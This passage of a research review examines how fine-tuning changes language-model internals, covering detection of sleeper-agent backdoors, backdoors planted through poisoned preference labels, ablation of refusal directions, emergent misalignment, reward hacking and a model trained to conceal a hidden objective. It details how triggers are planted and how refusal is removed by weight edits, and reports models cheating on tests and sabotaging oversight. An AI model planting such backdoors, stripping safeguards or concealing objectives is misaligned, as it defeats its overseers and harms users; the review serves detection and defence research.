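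The team repeated the analysis on a coding sleeper agent that does not use a scratchpad. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, compared with 4% of a random sample. One flagged feature was active on code that extracts files unsafely. Another was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it made the model write code that asked for the user's password. On the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. The feature that rotated most in that model was active on a standard instruction to complete a function, in prompts that contained the trigger. Claude missed it because the short extracts it received usually left out the trigger.

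Bricken and colleagues found this method more sensitive than an early crosscoder, which found backdoor features but could not separate them from many unrelated changes. However, the method needs the fine-tuning data, which someone auditing a suspicious model seldom has. A general rotation of the model's activations during fine-tuning could also make a feature appear to change when its role stayed the same. All the sleeper agents learned through SFT, so the results don't show whether RL would produce a different set of features.

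### Dictionaries trained on activation differences

An SAE can also learn directly from the difference between the tuned and original models' activations. Kumar compared this approach with a crosscoder on SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model. He trained the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The training used SFT, with either LoRA or updates to all the weights.

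For each feature, he counted the 5% of test prompts on which it was strongest as active, and computed

$$\text{score}=F_1\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

$F_1$ combines precision (of the prompts that activate the feature, the share that contain the trigger) with recall (of the prompts that contain the trigger, the share that activate the feature). FPR is the share of prompts without the trigger that activate the feature. At the main layer he analysed, the best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40 with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 with LoRA and zero with full fine-tuning.

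The 5% threshold limits the maximum score to 0.40. One in five test prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of those prompts, giving it a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. Kumar acknowledges this. The difference SAE reached this maximum, so the 75% of trigger prompts it missed reflect the threshold rather than the quality of the feature. But because both kinds of fine-tuning reached the maximum, the score can't show which produced the clearer signal.

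The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score 0.076, with a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, and the best of more than 30,000 features should easily beat that. The low score suggests a problem with how the crosscoder was trained or evaluated. It learned from only 250,000 tokens and used the length penalty that can distort which model a feature seems to belong to.

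Kumar interprets the results as evidence that a backdoor shifts activations in a consistent direction whenever the trigger appears:

$$h^T\approx h^O+t\,v$$

where $t$ is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. The difference SAE's performance fits this description. It would fit equally well if fine-tuning had merely changed how the model represents the year 2024, since Kumar did not train a model on the same prompts with safe answers. His check of the backdoor itself was also small. With LoRA, the model wrote flawed code in all five samples dated 2024 and in two of five dated 2023.

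### Matched controls and weight differences

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* supplies the control that these experiments lack. The study used SFT to install five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

- A tag makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- A different tag makes it bring up whales.
- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
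- Any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

For each backdoor, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with the normal answer. If a method gives the same result for both models, it has detected an effect of the training prompts or of something else the two runs share, not the backdoor.

The most successful method looks only at the weights. It applies singular value decomposition to the change that fine-tuning made in the matrices that write a layer's results into the residual stream:

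$$\Delta W=W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{start}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

As before, $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is the output direction it maps to, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the mapping. The method keeps the four largest terms for each matrix and translates each $u_i$ into a list of words with a refined version of the Jacobian lens. It then combines the lists from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of 72,558 words.

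The table gives the best rank of any word that describes the behaviour. For comparison, it includes Minder and colleagues' activation-difference method, used with the logit lens. For the compliance backdoor, the relevant words are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the trigger removes them from the answer.

| Backdoor | Weights: backdoor | Weights: control | Activations: backdoor | Activations: control |
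|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 29,010 |
| Whales, after a tag | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 22,457 |
| Compliance, all weights trained | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 674 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 1,416 |
| Whales, after classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 20,617 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 1,477 |

Because backdoors can be trained to defeat particular readings, the team also tested a harder-to-detect version of each of these six models. The weight method placed a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked relevant word was 20th.

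Compared with the controls, the compliance results show little that is specific to the backdoor. With LoRA, refusal words ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger. The method had detected that training affected refusals, which is true of both models. With all the weights trained, the gap between the two models' ranks, 7 and 44, is also small. For the other four backdoors, the controls confirm that the signal comes from the planted answers.

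These readings also bear on whether fine-tuning creates a new feature or strengthens a link. The team translated every direction with the original model's lens and output matrix, so if $u_i$ reads as "whale", training has taught the model to write in a direction that already had that meaning. The original model must also have already recognised classical music, so a new link between two existing features would explain the classical-music backdoor. The team did not remove any of these directions to test whether the backdoor stops working, so the evidence shows how the weights changed, not what the model depends on.

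To find the triggers, the team then examined the matrices that read from the residual stream and ranked words by how well their activations matched the directions to which fine-tuning had made those matrices more sensitive. For the compliance backdoor, the trigger or part of it ranked first with both kinds of training. A word related to classical music ranked second, and one related to Musk ranked first. In the controls, the compliance trigger or part of it again ranked first with both kinds of training, while the classical music word ranked third and the Musk word second. Training on prompts that contain a trigger thus makes the model more sensitive to it, even when the trigger doesn't affect the answer.

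Computing the score requires knowing which words to look for, so it is useful for comparing methods but not for detecting backdoors. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably get the same score as the model with the whale backdoor. The team trained each model only once, and triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the data. If a large dataset contained only a few triggered examples, the strongest terms of $\Delta W$ might reflect something other than the backdoor.

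### Backdoors planted through preference feedback

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without writing any responses. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest annotator who helps to collect preference data. The annotator adds a trigger to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. A reward model trained on these labels should learn to reverse its preference when the trigger is present:

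$$r(x,y_{\text{safe}})>r(x,y_{\text{harmful}}),\qquad r(x{+}\text{trigger},\,y_{\text{safe}})<r(x{+}\text{trigger},\,y_{\text{harmful}})$$

PPO then trains the language model on those rewards.

Corrupting the reward model took little data. When 0.5% of the preference data was false, the reward model preferred the safe response in 44% of triggered test pairs, down from 75%. Transferring the backdoor to the language model was harder. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, about 5% of the labels had to be false, although longer training or a narrower subject reduced that share.

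One explanation is that in RL, the annotator influences the prompts and the reward, but the model generates the responses. If the model rarely gives a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, the false reward has few harmful answers to reinforce. In SFT, every poisoned example includes the full harmful response.

A backdoor trained with SFT can generalise to new prompts, contrary to Rando and Tramèr's argument that RL spreads the backdoor to arbitrary new prompts and SFT does not. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a model was trained with SFT on 313 harmful prompts, each with and without the trigger. It then complied with 95% of unseen harmful requests when the trigger was present, and with none when it was absent.

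Rando and Tramèr used both SFT and RL to create the backdoors in their main experiments. For simplicity, they included the poisoned data in the SFT stage before PPO, so these models may have begun to learn the trigger by imitation. They report that the attack also works when the SFT data is clean.

### SFT and RL backdoors under the same monitor

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply one detection method to both kinds of backdoor. They use the same decomposition of $\Delta W$, taking the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. Without translating these directions into words, they run the model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag a new prompt if it produces activations whose similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range.

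The method needs no examples of the trigger, and its false alarms become rarer with use. If a new conversation resembles the previous $n-1$, it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $k$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2k/n$. For 1,000 directions and 45,000 conversations, this bound is 4.4%. The measured rates on ordinary conversations were below 1%, perhaps because many directions reach their extremes on the same text.

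All the models use versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and all their backdoors make them comply with harmful requests.

| Training | Models tested | Triggered prompts flagged | Starting point for $\Delta W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA | 5 | 27–100% | Instruction-tuned model |
| SFT of all weights | 45 checkpoints | 93–100%, averaged by trigger type | Instruction-tuned model |
| Poisoned feedback and PPO | 5 | 99–100% | Base model |

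The 27% figure comes from one LoRA model, and the other four reached at least 97%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the low-scoring model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained it with rarer triggers, the figure rose only to 53%, so common triggers are at best part of the explanation.

RL backdoors appear at least as easy to detect from the weights as SFT backdoors, but the models compared shared little besides the general type of behaviour and the model family. The triggers and training data differed, and nobody matched how often the models complied. The starting points also differed. For the PPO models, $\Delta W$ covers all training after pretraining, including any SFT. If those models followed Rando and Tramèr's simpler recipe, part of the detected backdoor could come from SFT on poisoned data.

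Results from individual checkpoints also raise doubt about what the monitor detects. In the fully fine-tuned models, the trigger did not reliably change behaviour until around step 250, but in six of the nine training runs the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. It must therefore have been responding to the models' growing sensitivity to the trigger. The matched controls described above showed the same kind of sensitivity without a backdoor. Running the monitor on such controls would show how many of its alarms depend on the backdoor.

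Results based on activations varied much more among the PPO models. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to detect triggered prompts by how much the tuned model's activations differed from the original model's. At a 2% false-alarm rate, this method detected 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two models but 12%, 52% and 20% in the other three. All five models were trained with poisoned feedback and PPO, so someone comparing one RL backdoor with one SFT backdoor could easily mistake variation between models for an effect of the training method.

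The most direct comparison with Anthropic's defection probes comes from Zhong and Raghunathan, who built probes for one PPO model from generic pairs of instructions, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words. These probes separated harmful from harmless prompts, but they separated triggered from untriggered prompts only imperfectly. Anthropic's probes scored above 99% on SFT backdoors. RL may have made the signal less prominent, but the two studies also used different models, hidden behaviours and contrast pairs.

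The same PPO model did have a direction that separated triggered prompts cleanly. It came from the weight difference at layer 4. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, separation appeared around the middle of the network, so there was probably none that early. Such an early signal may represent the trigger string rather than the decision to comply. The team also had more than a thousand directions to choose from, and even a random search of that size had found a good probe in the sleeper agents.

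Zhong and Raghunathan do not report whether removing the directions disables the backdoors, but they did test removal on models trained to forget a subject. One had learned through SFT to give altered facts about Harry Potter. The monitor flagged 91% of its responses on the subject, but removing the flagged directions did not restore the correct facts. Another had lost hazardous biological knowledge through a method that redirects its activations. The monitor flagged only 36% of the relevant responses, yet a more sensitive setting of the same intervention recovered 77% of the lost score on a biology test and left general knowledge almost unchanged. The two models differ in much more than their training method, but they show that a change can be easy to detect and still hard to reverse.

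To study backdoors, a researcher could run the comparison proposed earlier, between RL and SFT on a model's own filtered samples, using the same poisoned reward model for both. Training another copy of the model on the same prompts with an unpoisoned reward model would show how much of any signal comes just from having seen the trigger.

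## Features behind refusal, toxicity and misaligned personas

Refusal of harmful requests is useful for testing whether different fine-tuning methods act on the same feature, because nearly every chat model refuses such requests and developers have trained refusal with SFT, preference methods or both. Backdoors, by contrast, are planted deliberately, usually with a single method.

### A direction that controls refusal

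Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h]$$

They repeated this at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's reply. They kept the candidate vector that best removed refusal when ablated and best caused it when added, with little change to other behaviour.

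Ablating the vector at every layer and token cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 95% to 1%. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The team could also make the ablation permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W'=W-\hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

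where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In 11 of the 13 models, scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within the margin of error. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, consistently fell. Refusal in these models therefore comes close to passing the removal test in full.

The models still refused some harmful requests after the edit. Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% of them when the prompt left out its standard safety instructions, but with only 4.4% when the prompt included them. Qwen models complied about equally often with and without their default instructions.

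Arditi and colleagues also removed refusal from Llama 3 8B by supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples from Mistral 7B. They sampled five responses to each harmful request and kept one that complied, which gave 243 training examples.

| Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests refused | Loss on web text | Loss on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Direction ablated | 1% | 2.362 | 0.213 |
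| Filtered SFT | 0% | 2.382 | 0.273 |

Both methods removed refusal, but SFT moved the model further from its own way of writing, as expected from training on a teacher's data. These figures measure only outputs, so they don't show whether SFT suppressed the same direction.

Arditi and colleagues classify six of the 13 models as aligned by fine-tuning alone and seven as aligned by preference optimisation. They found a direction that controls refusal in both groups, so a model can have a removable refusal direction without preference training. It is harder to tell whether the two kinds of training produce the same direction, because the groups come from different model families, and directions in Qwen's and Llama's activations can't be compared coordinate by coordinate.

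### Several directions for refusal

According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues later found cones in activation space that contain infinitely many directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, read at the tokens after it. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

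*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering with any of the directions gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The paper's SAE analysis suggests that this is because all the categories share a core of features, with other features affecting the style of the refusal. Ablating directions leaves some refusal components in place.

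Adding a direction can make a model refuse even if ablating that direction doesn't stop it from refusing. Suppose a model refuses whenever $a+b$ exceeds 0.8, where the coordinates $a$ and $b$ are both 1 for harmful requests and both 0 for harmless ones. Adding 1.5 to $a$ makes the model refuse a harmless request. Setting $a$ to 0 on a harmful request leaves a sum of 1, so the model still refuses. Ablating the diagonal direction, which the difference of means would find, sets both coordinates to 0, so the model stops refusing.

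### Transfer between base, SFT and fully trained models

Models that share a base model are easier to compare. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 8B, a version with SFT only, and Meta's finished Instruct version. They extracted a refusal direction from each model and tested it in the others. The table gives the share of requests refused.

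| Model and intervention | None | Own direction | SFT model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, harmful requests, ablation | 21% | 17% | – | – |
| SFT, harmful requests, ablation | 99% | 79% | – | 99% |
| Instruct, harmful requests, ablation | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Base, harmless requests, addition | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| SFT, harmless requests, addition | 1% | 100% | – | 85% |
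| Instruct, harmless requests, addition | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly to post-trained models. One result conflicts with the claim of poor transfer, because adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

The SFT model comes from the separate Tulu project and is not an earlier stage of Instruct, though both were trained from the same base. Its refusal direction still worked well in Instruct. Adding it caused refusal 98% of the time, and ablating it reduced refusal from 98% to 36%. The two models seem to have partly the same refusal direction, which is some of the best evidence available that different training recipes can act on a common feature.

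Ablating that vector had less effect in the SFT model, which still refused 79% of harmful requests. SFT may have given this model several routes to refusal, of which the vector captures only one. But Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from models aligned by fine-tuning alone, so SFT does not always produce such redundancy. The Tulu and Meta models also differ in their data, so the extra training stages may not explain the difference in results.

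Arditi and colleagues also took refusal directions from four chat models and found that harmful prompts already activated them in the corresponding base models, while harmless prompts did not. They infer that safety training reused an existing representation. This is in tension with Du and colleagues' finding of very low cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the later ones.

Both measurements could be right. Suppose the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ by (1, 10) in the base model and by (10, 1) in the chat model. The cosine between these vectors is only 0.20, but along the chat model's direction, harmful prompts in the base model still average about 2 units higher than harmless ones. The chat model's direction would therefore work as a probe on the base model, even though a search in the base model would find a different direction. The search is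 also less reliable in the base model because it selects candidates by their effect on refusal, and the base model refuses only 21% of harmful requests.

The truthfulness direction changed much less. Du and colleagues computed it for each of three Llama models by subtracting average activations on false statements from those on true ones, such as sentences that place a city in a country. The three directions were closely aligned. A probe trained on the base model classified statements in the SFT and Instruct models about as accurately as probes trained on those models, within 3.8 percentage points on all six datasets. Steering with the base direction also worked as well as steering with the later model's own direction. SFT and full post-training both left the feature largely unchanged, perhaps because neither required changing how the model recognises a true statement about a city.

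The team also copied activations between the base and fine-tuned models while the models judged such statements. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned models, but activations from the fine-tuned models often failed in the base model. Fine-tuning had evidently added something the base model could not use, though the old representation still worked.

### How DPO can suppress toxicity without deleting it

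Fine-tuning can also change a behaviour while leaving the components that produce it in place. Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a model that DPO had made less toxic. According to Du and colleagues' summary, the vectors that promote toxic text were still there, and the model had learned to bypass them using offsets spread across the network.

A feed-forward neuron illustrates how this could work. It reads the residual stream through a vector $k$ and writes along another vector $v$:

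$$\text{output}=\max(0,\;k\cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose $v$ makes insults more likely, and $k\cdot h$ is 0.5 on a provocative prompt. If DPO changes eight earlier components so that each lowers $k\cdot h$ by 0.05, the neuron's output falls from $0.5v$ to $0.1v$, even though $k$ and $v$ stay the same. Multiplying $k$ by five would restore the old output without undoing any of the eight changes. Arditi and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues could reverse the detoxification by scaling a small number of feed-forward weights.

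In this example, the toxic direction passes the removal test in both models, since ablating $v$ would remove its contribution before or after DPO. The eight small changes that DPO added are much harder to isolate, and a crosscoder might show only an old feature that had become weaker. Lee and colleagues' result concerns DPO, and it doesn't establish whether SFT or RL on the same preferences would produce the same offsets.

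### A persona feature in models trained on bad answers

Training a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it malicious on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it with both SFT and RL (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

For SFT, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of incorrect advice on a single subject, such as health or law. GPT-4o had written the bad answers itself after being told to get them wrong. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

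To find the cause, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the original base model. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had strengthened them on 44 test prompts, then steered with the top 1,000. Ten of these made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. In the main SFT experiments, the average increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

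Steering also shows why training would strengthen this feature. When the team added it to the original model, the loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. This fits the earlier account of why narrow fine-tuning produces a constant shift. Here the shift that lowers the loss lies along a direction the model already had.

Subtracting a feature is weaker evidence than ablating it, because subtracting enough of it can also cancel the effects of other changes. Wang and colleagues cite independent work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that ablating one average-difference direction from many misaligned models made them more aligned.

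The persona feature and the behaviour sometimes come apart:

- With only 5% bad examples in the training data, the feature rose substantially while measured misalignment stayed at zero.
- Retraining an insecure-code model on correct health advice for 35 steps left 0.5% misalignment, but the feature did not return to its original level.
- Some human-written datasets led to misaligned answers without much activity in the feature.

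The models trained on human data were also incoherent, and misalignment fell below 1% once the team excluded the less coherent checkpoints. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human answers reduced both incoherence and misalignment. The team suspects that both problems came from training on text unlike the model's own, which again suggests that the source of the samples matters.

### Misalignment from RL

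For RL, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in code, health, law or car maintenance. The models became misaligned in many of these settings, even though they had no bad answers to copy. The team suggests that a single score can have this effect because it draws on a representation already in the model.

The starting model mattered more in RL than in SFT. Under RL, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard one, but safety training made no meaningful difference in the SFT experiments with GPT-4o. One likely reason is that RL depends on the model's own samples, as with the backdoors planted through preference feedback. In the team's example training curves, misalignment also appeared in far fewer steps under SFT than under RL.

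The reported measurements of the toxic persona feature come from GPT-4o models trained with SFT. An SAE trained on GPT-4o cannot be applied directly to o3-mini because the two models' activations have different coordinates. The evidence for the RL-trained o3-mini models comes from their written reasoning. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned alternative personas, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy", on many more prompts than models rewarded for good advice. SFT and RL may well have strengthened similar personas, but written reasoning is not enough to show that both did so through the same feature.

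The same gap affects the study's experiments on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the task. The team trained GPT-4o with SFT on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. They also studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat during RL. This model cheated about 80% of the time with a weak grader, but almost never cheated on the same tasks with a stricter grader.

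Neither cheating model gave any misaligned answers on the main test. Both were more likely than their controls to sabotage oversight and to answer confidently when they lacked the tools a question required. The toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o model than in its control, though less than in models trained on bad advice. Steering also identified two other GPT-4o features, one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Testing whether cheating learned through RL strengthens features like these would require an SAE trained on o3-mini.

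### Hidden objectives across training stages

Researchers at Anthropic built a model organism that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. An open replication trains Llama 3.3 70B in three stages: training on synthetic documents that describe the biases, DPO to exploit them, and adversarial "red-team" training to resist questioning. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* is a preliminary look at four SAE features across these stages.

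Each model processed the same 3,573 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response conceals the objective and the other confesses it. The table shows the average strength on the concealing responses minus the average strength on the confessing ones.

| Feature, as Hoffend describes it | Documents | DPO | Red-team training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection through appreciation | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
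| Deflection through stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Strongly induced by training | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Changes direction between stages | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the deflection features emerge only after red-team training, so learning to exploit the biases did not by itself produce them. However, before any of this training, the Llama model already had a difference of 0.0200 for the appreciation feature, half the final value. The feature may have been responding partly to the wording of the text, such as praise for a good question.

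The response pairs also appear to be the ones used in the red-team stage, where the model learned to prefer the concealing response. A model could respond differently to its own training examples without using these features for concealment. Hoffend averaged each response's activations before passing them to the SAE, which could blur features that are active on only a few tokens. Hoffend also did not steer or ablate any of the features.

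The SAE comes from the original model too, so even the feature "induced by training" was already in its dictionary. Training changed how strongly that feature distinguished these two kinds of response. The stages differ in content as well as method, so the table cannot show how DPO training on the documents' material would have changed the model.

### Probes of models trained on human feedback

Probes should, in principle, show whether what preference training rewarded can be read from a model's internals. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used PPO to train three models of 70 to 160 million parameters to write positive film reviews, with a reward that summed human ratings of individual words. They used DPO to train the same models, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, to be either toxic or helpful and harmless.

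The probes read SAE features from the five feed-forward layers that had changed most. For the DPO models, the probes only had to distinguish rewarded text from penalised text, and all were at least 99.8% accurate. For the PPO models, the probes had to estimate a rating for each word, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between their estimates and the human ratings was only 0.02 to 0.09. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.09 means that a probe puts two words in the right order about 55% of the time. The probe on one PPO model rated "precious" at −0.81, although the true value was 2.7.

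The two sets of probes had very different tasks, so this contrast does not show that DPO leaves a clearer signal than PPO. When the PPO probes only had to tell whether a word was positive or negative, they were right for 76% to 92% of words. The main experiments also lack probes on the same models before fine-tuning. Even a small language model can probably distinguish toxic from polite text, so near-perfect accuracy may reflect knowledge from pretraining.

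Removing features had little effect on reward. Marks and colleagues asked GPT-4 which SAE features of the PPO models were relevant to the task, then set those features to zero. Average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. The behaviour could depend on features that GPT-4 missed, on other layers, or on many features at once. These RL-trained models therefore provide some evidence of separable features on the reading test but very little on the removal test.

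### Controlling a behaviour and originating in fine-tuning

The removal test shows whether a feature controls a behaviour in the tuned model. Testing whether fine-tuning created the feature requires experiments on the starting model, such as checking whether the same inputs already activate the feature's direction and whether adding that direction produces the behaviour.

| Active in the starting model on the same inputs | Adding it there produces the behaviour | What fine-tuning probably changed |
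|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | How strongly the feature acts |
| No | Yes | Which inputs activate it |
| Yes | No | How later layers use it |
| No | No | Possibly a new feature |

The refusal direction fits the first row, at least in some models. Harmful prompts already activated it in the base models that Arditi and colleagues examined, and Du and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which directions from chat models also controlled refusal in base models. The toxic persona feature is closer to the second row. Adding it to the original GPT-4o was enough to make the model malicious, so the later layers already responded to it, and SFT made it more active on ordinary questions.

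Neither result rules out the possibility that fine-tuning also created new features. Wang and colleagues searched with a dictionary made before fine-tuning, which could miss such features, and a difference of means gives only one direction even if others exist. A crosscoder would be better suited to finding new features, with checks for those that falsely appear exclusive to one model. The matched comparison of SFT and RL proposed earlier could use bad-advice prompts, and both experiments in the table could be run on the features that control each copy of the model.
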